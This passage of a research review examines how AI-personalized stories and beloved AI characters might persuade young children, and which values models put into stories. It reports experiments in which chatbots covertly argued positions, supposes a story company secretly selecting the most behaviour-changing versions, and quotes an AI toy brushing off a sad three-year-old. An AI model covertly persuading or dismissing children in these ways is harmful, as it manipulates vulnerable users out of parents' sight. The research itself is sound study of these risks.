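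The experiment can't establish that the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. The paper originally concluded that they did, but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated the comparison between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them, and that the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07). The estimate still favors personalization, and each condition was small, so a real benefit is quite possible.

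The largest study suggests that personalization makes AI very slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues. The average conversation moved opinions by roughly 9 percentage points. Personalization added 0.43 points, and no method of personalizing added more than one point.

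Other factors mattered far more than personalization. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, but it also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. Training a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies increased the persuasive effect of two open models, one small and one large, by an average of 2.3 points, about five times the benefit of personalization. A story company could similarly generate 12 versions of each story and select the one most likely to change a child's behavior. This selection could influence the child more than the use of their name and photo, which parents might worry about, and parents would not be able to see it.

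### When personal details backfire

In most of these experiments, the researchers hid the tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's details, because people dislike discovering that someone has targeted them. In a personalized story, by contrast, the parent and child can see the details on every page.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested personalization that the AI disclosed to users. The 407 participants read about a fictional city planning flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. They then talked with an AI assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant told some people it would tailor its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies. For some, it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

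The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either personal context or warmth made it less persuasive, but adding both left it roughly as persuasive as the neutral version. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and personalization did not detectably change how many. A clumsy phrase like "based on your background in nursing" may have sounded like a sales technique. It would probably bother children less, because they are often delighted to find themselves in a book and aren't used to getting junk mail with their name on it.

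In two studies of AI-written donation appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that messages personalized for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less money than generic ones. Correctly personalized messages raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies. Children may also react badly to wrong details. If a story gives Mina a dog when she has a cat, she may get distracted and talk about her cat for the rest of the story.

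### AI stories about the reader's own life

Almost all of these experiments used arguments rather than stories. The best evidence on personalized AI stories comes from *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The system in this study asks adults about their lives, then writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem affects them personally. Participants continue the story for about six minutes, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

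In one experiment, 1,007 Americans did one of three tasks. Some wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. Others read an existing story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. The rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. In a second experiment, with 894 people, the problem was a cyberattack on satellites.

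Compared with the ready-made stories, the personalized stories made both problems feel more personally relevant, by about 0.37 standard deviations. Their effect on opinions varied much more between the two topics. They increased support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and for satellite security by 0.54. Compared with unrelated writing, the personalized science story had no significant effect on opinions, while the personalized satellite story had an effect of 0.67 standard deviations.

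An effect above 0.5 is large for a few minutes of writing, and far larger than any persuasiveness that personalization added to political arguments. But we can't tell from the experiments how much of it came from personalization. The ready-made stories had different plots and authors, and people only read them, while those in the personalized group helped write theirs. A fairer test would have asked people to use the same system to write about a stranger facing the same problem.

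Personalization made more difference for people who knew less about the topic. Among those unfamiliar with science funding, the personalized story increased support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the ready-made one. Among everyone else, the effect was close to zero. The pattern was similar but weaker for satellites. Children are unfamiliar with most subjects, so this is one of the more worrying results for them.

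Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured narrative transportation, or how absorbed people were in the story. The personalized stories seemed to change opinions mainly by making the problem feel relevant, and any increase in absorption came through that relevance. If the same is true of children, putting Mina in a story about a dentist might make the visit seem more real to her without making the story more gripping.

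A story may not need to be about the reader to have this effect. In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) gave 31 adults aged 61 to 82 AI-written stories about someone else with a health problem. Participants found a story more relatable and relevant when the character shared their goal and difficulty, such as trying to keep up a walking habit. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone walked more. The comparison stories were also all about diet, so they would have seemed less relevant to anyone who wanted to exercise. For a child who is afraid of a dark hallway, the closest equivalent is a story about an invented girl with the same fear.

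Good storytelling may matter more than either approach. *ARGUS* (2026) analyzed posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Posts that aroused curiosity and suspense were more likely to persuade, and surprising posts were less likely to. These are only correlations, and in the large British study, telling a model to use stories worked less well than telling it to use facts. But that study tested adults on politics, and its result may not apply to young children, who have less patience for a list of evidence.

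### Repetition and ordinary use

Children hear bedtime stories night after night, but most research on AI persuasion uses single messages or similar one-off tests, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025). Only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalization.

The longest field experiment found very little persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved opinions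 by 0.36 standard deviations, about 10 times as much.

The secret version failed largely because it had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy, 40 percent of that group never saw basic income mentioned, and the rest saw it only a few times. A story app wouldn't have this problem, because the model writes every word. If the company's standing instructions favored heroes who never ask for help, a child could hear that message 56 times in eight weeks.

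A smaller test within the same project is closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. In the large British study, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

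Moral judgments can shift in the same way. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations changed adults' ratings of how immoral certain actions were, and that the change lasted at least 14 days. Rating a few invented situations differently two weeks later is well short of a change in values, despite the paper's title.

Familiarity with an AI system may matter more than how much information it has about the user. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 adults asked a model for relationship advice every day for five days. The model had access to earlier conversations for some people, a survey-based profile for others, and no personal information for the rest. Changes in how close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, came mostly from repeated use. Personalization did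 affect how people sought advice and shared information. The study didn't measure persuasion, but it suggests that a nightly story habit could build trust in an app even if the app didn't have the child's name.

### What the adult results suggest about children

Research on children and AI safety has mostly looked at other dangers. For instance, in *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 prompts that a child or teenager might send and tested whether models refused the harmful ones. No children took part. A model could pass this test and still write stories that persuade children of things their parents don't believe.

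Children are probably more persuadable than the adults in these experiments because they have less persuasion knowledge and less information to weigh against a message. An adult who hears that strangers are usually dangerous, or that boys don't like dancing, can think of exceptions, but a four-year-old may not know any. Children also hear stories from people they trust, and they often ask for the same story again, so they may hear its message many times.

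On the other hand, a child has to understand a message before it can persuade her. Adults in the science-funding experiment knew what the story was about, but many of the kindergartners who watched the *Clifford* episode about tolerance didn't understand its lesson. The methods that work best on adults also suit children poorly. The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims and answered objections. A 10-page picture book contains few claims and can't respond to a child's doubts, although an interactive storyteller could.

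Children can also stop listening. Most adults in these experiments were paid to take part, whereas a child who is bored by a personalized book, as some in WIRED's report were, can ask for a different one. Parents can interrupt too, and one remark such as "I don't think that was very kind, do you?" may influence a child more than the page it refers to.

These points suggest that children could be most persuadable by story morals from about five to eight, when many can follow a simple moral but don't yet see that someone chose it for them. Younger children would miss more of the message, and older ones would be better at resisting it. Some advertising research is consistent with older children being less persuadable, since they liked the advertised brand less in several of the experiments that Packer and colleagues review. But nobody appears to have tested this age pattern with stories, and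 the ages would probably vary with the moral. "Don't hit" is easy to understand at three, while a message about which kinds of people deserve sympathy might confuse a six-year-old and persuade a 10-year-old.

Research on adults gives little reason to think that adding a child's name, age or hometown to a story would make its moral much more persuasive, and the one small experiment on naming the hero after the child found that it didn't increase sharing. The more plausible risk is that a story places something unfamiliar, such as a new school, a hospital or a family from another country, in the child's own life before she has any experience of it. Her first idea of a hospital might then come from a model's prediction of what would happen to her there.

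## What changes when the storyteller is a character the child loves?

Young children often learn better from a character they know and like, and a friendly machine can make them more willing to do what it asks. The evidence on learning is stronger, and some of it covers several months. No published experiment appears to have tested whether children take a moral more seriously when a beloved character tells it, so the available evidence is indirect and comes from studies of math lessons, cereal boxes and robots.

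Generative AI lets products such as Curio's Gabbo and FoloToy's plush toys hold open-ended conversations and make up stories, but there is still little research on how children use them (*If My Toy Could Talk*, 2026). Suppose Mina has slept next to a talking toy rabbit for a year, and the rabbit, not her mother, now tells her about the tunnel.

### One-sided friendships

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship in 1956, when they wrote about people who felt they knew radio and television performers. They called this feeling "intimacy at a distance". *Tweens’ Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers* distinguishes a parasocial *interaction*, which is what someone thinks, feels and does during a program, from the *relationship* that may develop when such interactions are repeated. Mina is having an interaction when she shouts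 an answer at a cartoon character who has paused for a reply. If she later wants to invite the character to her birthday party, she probably has a relationship with it.

Toddlers can't answer questions about friendship, so researchers watch whether they nurture a toy version of the character, for example by hugging it. For older children, they use questionnaires. In *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters*, Calvert, Putnam and colleagues (2020) describe earlier research in which parents answered questions about their child's favorite character. The answers fell into three groups: whether the child was attached to the character and treated it as a person, how real it seemed, and whether it had humanlike needs.

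When the researchers questioned three- to six-year-olds, only the answers about attachment and friendship were consistent enough to use. The children's test therefore has four items, on whether the character is cute, is a friend, can be trusted and makes the child feel safe. Children answer by choosing one of five smiley faces. In the version about Dora the Explorer, a cartoon girl who teaches preschoolers, one item asks, "Do you believe what Dora tells you?" A child who scores high on attachment has therefore usually said that she believes the character. The test is fairly rough, as children's scores for Dora correlated only weakly (0.23 to 0.32) with their parents' reports of how much the children liked her.

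### Elmo and the nesting cups

Sandra Calvert's group at Georgetown University has studied how these bonds affect learning. In *Toddlers’ Learning From Socially Meaningful Video Characters*, Lauricella, Gola and Calvert (2011) randomly assigned 48 toddlers aged 21 months to three groups. One group watched a video of an Elmo puppet arranging cups by size and putting the smaller ones inside the larger ones. Another watched the same task done by DoDo, a puppet they didn't know. The last group saw no video. The researchers then gave the toddlers real cups and scored how well they nested them.

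The toddlers who had watched Elmo did better than those who had watched DoDo. DoDo had an Elmo-like voice, according to The Toy Book's *New Study Says Elmo Helps Toddlers’ Early Learning Skills*, so the voice probably doesn't explain the difference.

*When Seeing Is Better than Doing* suggests that a toddler who already knows Elmo doesn't have to work out who he is, which leaves more working memory for the cups. This explanation doesn't require affection, but trust could also play a part. Calvert and colleagues cite an experiment in which toddlers copied more actions from a video of their mother than from the same video with a stranger. The Elmo experiment can't separate familiarity from trust, and Elmo may also be a more appealing puppet than DoDo.

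To rule out that last possibility, the group made an unknown character familiar. The Children's Digital Media Center's *Recently Completed STEM Studies* describes how some toddlers watched videos of the character and played with it for three months, starting at 18 months old. These toddlers then watched it demonstrate the cups on video and did significantly better than toddlers who saw no demonstration. Toddlers who first saw the character in that video did not do significantly better than the no-demonstration group. Of the toddlers who knew the character, those who had nurtured it during play scored higher.

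The next experiment added personalization and included 48 toddlers. Some spent three months with an interactive toy programmed with their name and favorite things, others had a toy that wasn't personalized, and a control group had no toy and saw no demonstration. At 21 months, after watching the character demonstrate the cups, toddlers with the personalized toy did significantly better than the control group, but those with the other toy did not. Toddlers also became more nurturing toward the personalized toy over time, and the more nurturing ones learned more.

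This is some of the best evidence that personalizing a character, rather than a story, helps very young children learn, but if the groups were equal, each had only 16 toddlers. The center's summary also compares each toy with the control group but not with the other toy. One toy can reach statistical significance and the other narrowly miss it even when they teach almost equally well. The link with nurturing is also uncertain, because toddlers who look after toys may be more advanced in other ways.

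### A Dora who listens

Television characters ask questions and then respond as if every child had answered correctly. Calvert and colleagues built a computer game in which Dora could respond to what each child said. She asked children, who were almost five on average, to help her collect things for a birthday party and to solve problems such as "What does 3 and 1 make?" A researcher behind a screen, not an AI, listened to the child and picked Dora's replies from a menu.

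The researchers ran three studies. In the last two, they also gave the children four addition problems with real objects, such as stickers, to see whether the children could use the rule away from the screen. The table leaves out children who already knew the rule.

| Children | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Children with stronger and weaker attachment to Dora | Almost 6 seconds faster per problem for each extra point of attachment |
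| 64 | Dora or an unseen narrator, both responsive | No difference in speed, but 0.49 more problems right with real objects after Dora |
| 51 | A Dora who responded or one who didn't | 0.68 more problems right with real objects after the responsive Dora |

Both Dora herself and her responses seem to have helped children apply the rule, by about half a problem out of four. But during the game, children learned just as quickly from the narrator. The responsive Dora also got children to say more numbers aloud, which explained part of her advantage. Small talk about a child's age or favorite color of balloon made no significant difference in any of the studies. A talking toy may therefore help a child learn more by responding to the child's answers than by making small talk.

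The result for attachment is only a correlation. Children who like Dora may also like talking games or feel more relaxed in them. Few of these children loved her: they gave her about 3.5 out of 5 for attachment, and in the first study no parent named her as their child's favorite. Nearly all the parents had a college degree, and Evan Barba, who worked on the studies, said in The Hoya's *psychology professor pens article about virtual characters in child education* that it would be impossible to say the findings hold for all children learning math.

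These results seem to conflict with the sharing experiment by Larsen and colleagues, in which children learned less from animal characters than from human ones. But the children didn't already know those animals, and the lesson was of a different kind. Three stickers and one more make four no matter who says so, whereas a child who hears about a generous raccoon has to decide that the story applies to her. A rabbit Mina loves might therefore teach her to count without making her more likely to share.

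### Characters on the box

Food companies have long used children's favorite characters to sell their products. Roberto, Baik and colleagues (2010) gave 40 four- to six-year-olds pairs of identical foods, with a popular cartoon character on one of the two packages. The children tended to say the food with the character tasted better, and most chose it as their snack. The effect was weaker for carrots than for graham crackers and gummy fruit snacks.

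Lapierre, Vaala and Linebarger (2011) had 80 children of about the same age taste a cereal from a box that either did or didn't show penguins from the film *Happy Feet*. Children who saw the penguins rated the cereal 4.70 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.16 for those who didn't, a difference of about *d* = 0.5. The penguins raised ratings most when the box said "Sugar Bits" instead of "Healthy Bits". Children seem to have learned that sugar is supposed to be bad, and the characters helped override that lesson.

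Kotler, Schiffman and Hanson (2012) found that preschoolers were willing to try more pieces of a healthy food when a favorite character promoted it than when an unknown one did. But a character made less difference when the choice was between a healthy food and a sugary or salty one. If the same is true of stories, a beloved character may influence a child most when she has no strong preference yet, such as when she is deciding whether an unfamiliar school is a nice place.

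These experiments tested a character's picture on a package, which children usually saw once. The characters didn't speak, but a story could give them reasons for liking the cereal.

### Robots that adapt their stories

Children treat talking machines much as they treat people, at least in some respects. In *Conversing with children* (Hyde, Kiesler and colleagues, 2014), children talked by video with the same adult, who appeared once as herself and once as a cartoon character. The children's gaze, gestures and amount of speech did not differ between the two conversations. *Language Development in the Digital Age* describes an experiment by Breazeal and colleagues in which two robots told children aged three to five about unfamiliar animals. The children remembered what the robots told them and paid more attention to the robot whose movements responded better to theirs.

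A robot's voice also affects how children take in a story. In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, Kory Westlund and colleagues (2017) had a robot read a picture book to 45 preschoolers in either a lively voice or a flat one. Children who heard the lively voice copied more of the robot's story when they retold it, and told longer versions four to six weeks later. Children who answered more of the robot's questions also knew more of the story's new words, but mainly if they heard the lively voice. The correlation was 0.62 with the lively voice and 0.13 with the flat one, though the difference between these correlations narrowly missed statistical significance.

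Two longer projects used robots that adapted to each child. In one, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) put a storytelling robot in a preschool for two months, where 17 children played with it eight times. For some children, the robot matched the difficulty of its stories to the child's language. Over time, the children used more of the robot's words and phrases in their own stories, and the increase was greater for those who heard matched stories. Children who copied more phrases scored higher on a vocabulary test.

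Park and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment with 67 children aged four to six, many of whom were still learning English. For three months, a robot in their schools chose stories for some children based on each child's language skills and signs of interest, such as facial expressions. Other children heard stories in a fixed order, and a control group had no robot. The children with the adaptive robot were more engaged, learned more words and used more of the sentence structures in the stories.

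This experiment comes closer than any other published one to testing adaptive stories over months. It shows that a system can learn what holds one child's attention and use that to teach her more. But the robot chose from existing stories and didn't put the child in them. The researchers also designed it to improve children's language, whereas a company could use the same method to keep children listening longer.

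### When the machine is wrong

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested whether children would follow robots that were obviously wrong. They used a classic test of conformity, in which people say which of several lines is the same length as another. Children aged seven to nine answered correctly 87 percent of the time when alone. When they sat with three small robots that sometimes all gave the same wrong answer, their accuracy fell to 75 percent, and about three-quarters of their mistakes matched the robots'. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots.

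The children had no bond with these robots, so the experiment shows that attachment isn't necessary for conformity. It also used three robots together, which puts more pressure on a child than one toy would. Even under that pressure, most of the children's answers were right.

Older students may follow a robot when they are unsure of the answer. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), high-school students answered questions, heard a robot's answers and could then change their own. They disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer 117 of those times. Switching was often sensible, since the robot was right in 83 of these cases, but it was wrong in the other 34. Students who had used chatbots more were more likely to follow the robot, even when it was wrong.

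*Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) reports an experiment with a storytelling robot and 86 children aged three to eight. To build a friendlier relationship with some of the children, the robot adapted its speech to theirs and told them it had trouble hearing and speaking. These children saw the robot as more humanlike than the other children did and were more likely to do one of the things it asked. They also used more of the story's new words when they retold it.

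A study of nine children suggests the opposite. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026) describes a game in which an AI gave children a wrong explanation. All four children who played with a partner-like AI questioned it. Of the five who played with a tool-like AI, one questioned it, two looked for evidence and two didn't respond. Children may feel freer to contradict a friend than a machine that sounds like an authority, but the sample is far too small to be sure.

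Robots can also influence how generous children are. Peter, Kühne and Barco (2021) had 61 children aged eight to ten play a game with a robot and decide after each round whether to give away stickers. They gave away more when the robot gave away many than when it gave away few. They also expected other children to be more generous, which suggests that the robot changed what they thought was normal. This comes closer to a moral lesson than the line test, but the researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted, and the robot gave an example instead of telling a story.

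### What children tell AI toys

In March 2026, University of Cambridge researchers published a study of 14 young children who played with Gabbo, a soft toy that holds conversations using generative AI. *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* says that children hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it. When one five-year-old said this, it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." When a three-year-old said "I'm sad," it replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going."

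The researchers worry that children may confide in such a toy instead of an adult and then get no comfort from either. That is plausible, but children have long hugged teddy bears, and Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said the children's affection for the toy might just reflect a vivid imagination. The study didn't compare the toy with an ordinary one or follow the children at home to see whether they confided less in their parents.

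Older children can be much less affectionate. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that eight children aged six to 11 played with three Curio toys during two visits to the University of Washington. They were curious at first, but grew frustrated when the toys misunderstood them. They called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them into the ocean. Better speech recognition would remove much of this frustration, which may be one of the things that stops children from becoming attached.

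*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of children under 18 who used chatbots based on language models. In 20 of them, children formed a social tie with the chatbot, as a playmate, teacher, close friend or even parent. When a chatbot went silent, some children said it was tired, scared or dead. Ten studies involved characters that didn't look human, such as a tree, an emu and a lagoon, and children still treated them as if they had minds. Making a toy look less human may therefore do little to prevent attachment if it talks like a person.

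Some children in the review told chatbots about family conflicts and even suicidal thoughts, partly because they felt a chatbot wouldn't judge them. Jayathilake and Ma found such disclosures only among children of about seven or older. But they found few studies of children aged two to six, so the lack of examples doesn't show that younger children keep their feelings to themselves. In an experiment, Bethel, Stevenson and Scassellati (2011) found that preschoolers were about as likely to tell a secret to a robot as to an adult.

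Many children know that a chatbot is a program and still ask whether it is happy. Jayathilake and Ma call this "dual consciousness" and consider it protective. But they found that the youngest children didn't recognize disclaimers such as "As an AI language model". So a rabbit that reminds Mina it is only a computer might not change how she feels about it.

A child who confides in a character reveals fears and wants that the software can use to persuade her. If Mina tells her rabbit that Theo has stopped playing with her, the next story can comfort her, but it can also present the rabbit as the only friend who never leaves. Children who rarely recognize persuasive intent in a commercial would have even less reason to suspect it in a friend.

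Losing a talking toy can also upset children. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $800 AI robot for children, would probably stop working because, unlike an ordinary teddy bear, it relied on the company's servers. Parents posted videos of their children crying, though the videos don't show how common such distress was or how long it lasted.

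These toys are already easy to buy. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that later that month, 52 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords called for shops to stop selling the toys until someone proves they are safe.

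### A chatbot, a parent or both

A parent's presence might change how a child responds to an AI storyteller. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 children aged five and six to make up stories with an AI character, with a parent, and with both together, for up to 10 minutes each time. The character, Fluffo, was an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4, and a researcher checked its lines before the child heard them.

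The children thought Fluffo had many mental abilities. On average, they agreed with 4.0 of five statements about its ability to see, hear and otherwise perceive things, and 4.4 of five about its ability to know and learn. They rated their parents higher, but only four of 19 preferred the session with just their parent, while eight preferred the one with just Fluffo and seven preferred the one with both. Even so, children and parents exchanged more than four times as many conversational turns as children and Fluffo did in the same amount of time.

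The children wore caps that used light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain, and eighteen gave usable data. Children who thought Fluffo could perceive more had more activity in an area linked to thinking about other minds when they were alone with Fluffo, and less when a parent joined in. Those with more of this activity when alone with Fluffo also said they felt more scared at the end. Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent may help a child make sense of an unfamiliar machine.

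The study provides only weak evidence for that. The session with both partners always came last, so the children had already got used to Fluffo. The researchers also measured each child's activity relative to her own average across the three sessions. A high reading in one session therefore pushes down the others, and the lower activity with a parent may partly reflect the higher activity without one. The researchers also didn't correct the link with fear for the number of comparisons they made. Most of the children weren't scared at all, and the average fear rating was 1.27 on a scale that went up to at least 4.

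Having a parent there also helps because the parent can disagree with the character. If the rabbit tells Mina that brave girls never cry, her mother can tell her that they sometimes do.

### Who writes the character's lines

The evidence suggests that attachment to a character helps children learn, especially toddlers, who find it hard to learn from a screen. It also suggests that attachment gives power to whoever writes the character's lines. These may be the same effect. If Mina pays attention to her rabbit and believes what it tells her, she will learn more from it, whether the lesson is about adding one, eating carrots or wanting the rabbit's new accessories.

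Calvert hopes to use characters as teachers, but in BOLD's *Children's favorite media characters as teachers* she points out that companies buy and sell them to bring children "toys, foods, messages, and fun". Her group designed the Dora game so that other characters could easily replace Dora, and a company could as easily keep a character and change what it teaches.

An AI toy differs from a television puppet mainly in how its lines are produced and who hears them. Elmo's writers give every child the same lines, and any parent or journalist can watch the program. A toy's lines come from a model that follows a company's instructions, and the child often hears them in a bedroom with nobody else listening. The company could change those instructions overnight, and Mina's rabbit would still look and sound the same to her. She couldn't know that the trust she formed before the update might not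 be a good reason to believe what the rabbit says after it.

A beloved character's influence is probably limited, though. Children resisted the robots' wrong answers most of the time, and favorite characters had trouble making healthy food as appealing as sweets. Some children insult an AI toy within an hour of first using it. Parents also have a stronger bond with their children than any toy does, and they can turn the toy off. The most concerning situation is when a trusted character talks about a subject the child knows little about and no adult is in the room.

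Only the effects on learning have much evidence over months, which comes from toddlers who spent three months with a toy or puppet and from the two robot projects in schools. In the preschool project, children also copied the robot's way of speaking more over time, which may be a sign of a growing bond. Experiments on obedience and conformity have mostly lasted a single session, and the evidence on disclosure and distress comes mainly from short studies and anecdotes. No published study appears to have followed children who grew attached to an AI storyteller and checked, months later, whether they had come to share the values in its stories.

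## Which values do AI models put into children's stories by default?

AI models tend to write gentle, tidy stories that favor kindness, security and tradition, and they describe girls and boys slightly differently. The strength of these tendencies depends on the model, the language and the wording of the request. Researchers have mostly counted words, characters and settings, so there is less evidence about the stories' morals.

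### What a short request leaves open

If a parent types "a bedtime story for Maya, 5", the model has to make up everything except the name, the age and the time of day. Suppose the story begins with a fox taking Maya's kite. The table shows four of the choices the model still has to make.

| What the model chooses | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the kite back | Maya, on her own | Maya and her grandmother, after Maya asks for help |
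| What happens to the fox | Maya forgives him | He has to mend the kite |
| What Maya does with the kite | She gives the fox a turn | She keeps it safe at home |
| How the story ends | Maya is glad to be back in bed | Maya plans a longer trip |

These four choices alone allow 16 combinations of values. One favors independence, forgiveness, sharing and home, while another favors asking for help, making amends, looking after your things and adventure. Picking "kindness" from StoryKit's menu of lessons would settle only some of these choices.

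Readers may also disagree about what a finished story teaches. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) gives the example of Aesop's fable about a hardworking ant who refuses to share his food with a grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, while another may conclude that those who have plenty should share.

### Where the defaults come from

Default lessons can come from the text a model learns from, its later training, the company's hidden instructions and the company's filters.

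Models first learn from text that includes many stories by people, so they pick up common plots and prejudices. Some training text also has lessons built in. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) describes a collection of AI-written children's stories in Indian languages for training small models. One of its templates is for a moral story in which a character learns something about a theme, and even the mystery template requires a lesson. A model trained on these stories would probably learn to include lessons in children's stories.

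Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on judgments about which answers are better, which may make a rare kind of story common. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using requests as simple as "Write a story". About half the stories included a lighthouse, and more than a quarter included the name Elias, which was about 900 times as common as in a collection of recent novels. At least one of 11 words, such as "lighthouse", "Elias" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories.

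Hamilton and Mimno searched the public training data of the Allen Institute's model for the source. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3 percent among sample answers, 8 percent in data that taught the model which of two answers people prefer, and 11 percent in the final stage, which rewards good answers. The researchers suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice, but they haven't tested this. If a few thousand examples can influence the settings of a model's stories this much, a small set of approved stories might influence their morals just as much.

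A story app's hidden instructions can put the same lesson into every story. Its filters limit which lessons are possible. If a filter blocks every mention of death, the app can't help a child think about her grandfather's funeral. Most researchers send their requests straight to the models, so their results don't show how an app's instructions and filters change the stories.

### How stories change with the child and the parent

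*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,531 personalized bedtime stories by GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral. Each request described the family in a few words, such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." The researchers varied the child's gender and the parent's role, and most requests also included the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. They sent each request to each model five times.

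Two people read 1,000 of the stories and listed the hero's traits, and GPT-4o labeled the rest. The labels also covered the landscape, the type of settlement and the family's wealth. The two readers' trait lists scored 84.5 for similarity to each other, where 100 means identical, and GPT-4o's lists scored 75.5 against the readers'. The automatic labels are therefore usable but less precise than the readers'.

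Descriptions of appearance increased by 55.26 percent when the hero was a girl instead of a boy, but physical traits made up only about 13 percent of all the traits in the stories. Mental traits, such as curiosity, made up 34 percent, emotional traits 29 percent and moral traits, such as kindness, 19 percent. Words like "hair", "gentle" and "loving" were more typical of heroes in stories for daughters, and "adventurous", "brave" and "hero" were more typical of those for sons. These correlations were weak, at 0.14 or less.

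The parent's background made a much more visible difference.

| Parent in the request | A common setting | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Tajik | Mountains | 99% |
| Brazilian | Forests and other green places | 92% |
| Japanese | A village | 82% |
| Middle Eastern | Desert | 76% |
| White | A magical or imaginary place | 74% |
| Egyptian | Desert | 61% |

Stories for non-Western children also put far more emphasis on heritage, tradition and family. Heroes with African American parents were often proud of their heritage, while heroes with atheist parents were often open-minded and curious.

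A parent who mentions being Egyptian may well want Egypt in the story, so including it isn't necessarily a bias. But most Egyptians live near the Nile, and most Japanese people live in cities. If the stories are usually set elsewhere in these countries, a child in Cairo or Tokyo might hear many stories about her own country but few set in a neighborhood like hers.

Whether the parent was a mother or a father made little difference to the stories. About 61 percent of the stories for mothers and 62 percent of those for fathers took place in villages. A program that guessed the parent's role from the text was right 41 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for always guessing the most common role. The paper's figures on settings for Christian, Hindu and Muslim parents are identical to its figures for "parents", fathers and mothers, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be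 used.

A larger study, *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), found a similar difference between girls and boys in newer models. It covered 62,873 short bedtime stories that 16 models wrote in response to requests that together mentioned 35 countries. Words about acting and achieving were 8.5 percent more common in stories for sons than in stories for daughters, and words about warmth and relationships were 6.7 percent less common. The balance between the two kinds of words differed in the same direction in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories.

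The difference is too small to notice in a single story. In a 150-word story, a son would hear about 0.4 more words about acting and achieving than a daughter, and about 0.5 fewer words about warmth. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their impressions of warmth matched the word counts fairly well. Their impressions of how active the characters were did not, so the extra words may not mean that boys' stories have more active heroes. Muthukumarana and colleagues say that their results don't establish that the stories harm children or are more stereotyped than stories by people. Neither they nor Rooein and colleagues read the stories to children.

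### Male animals, female animals and "it"

A name like Maya usually indicates that the hero is a girl, but not whether the bear she meets is male or female. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested what models do when nothing in the request suggests a gender. They gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says, "I must go to the river" (or farm, kitchen or store). They used seven different animals, and the models wrote 23,800 continuations.

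Overall, 41 percent of the animals were male and 2 percent were female. For the other 57 percent, the model used "it" or just repeated a phrase like "the bear". The table compares the models with about 1,300 adults who completed almost the same story for an earlier project.

| Writer | Male | Female | Neutral or by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63% | 2% | 36% |
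| GPT-4o | 40% | 3% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 4% | 62% |
| Mistral Medium | 28% | Under 1% | 72% |
| OLMo 3 | 12% | 3% | 85% |
| Adults | 40% | 13% | 47% |

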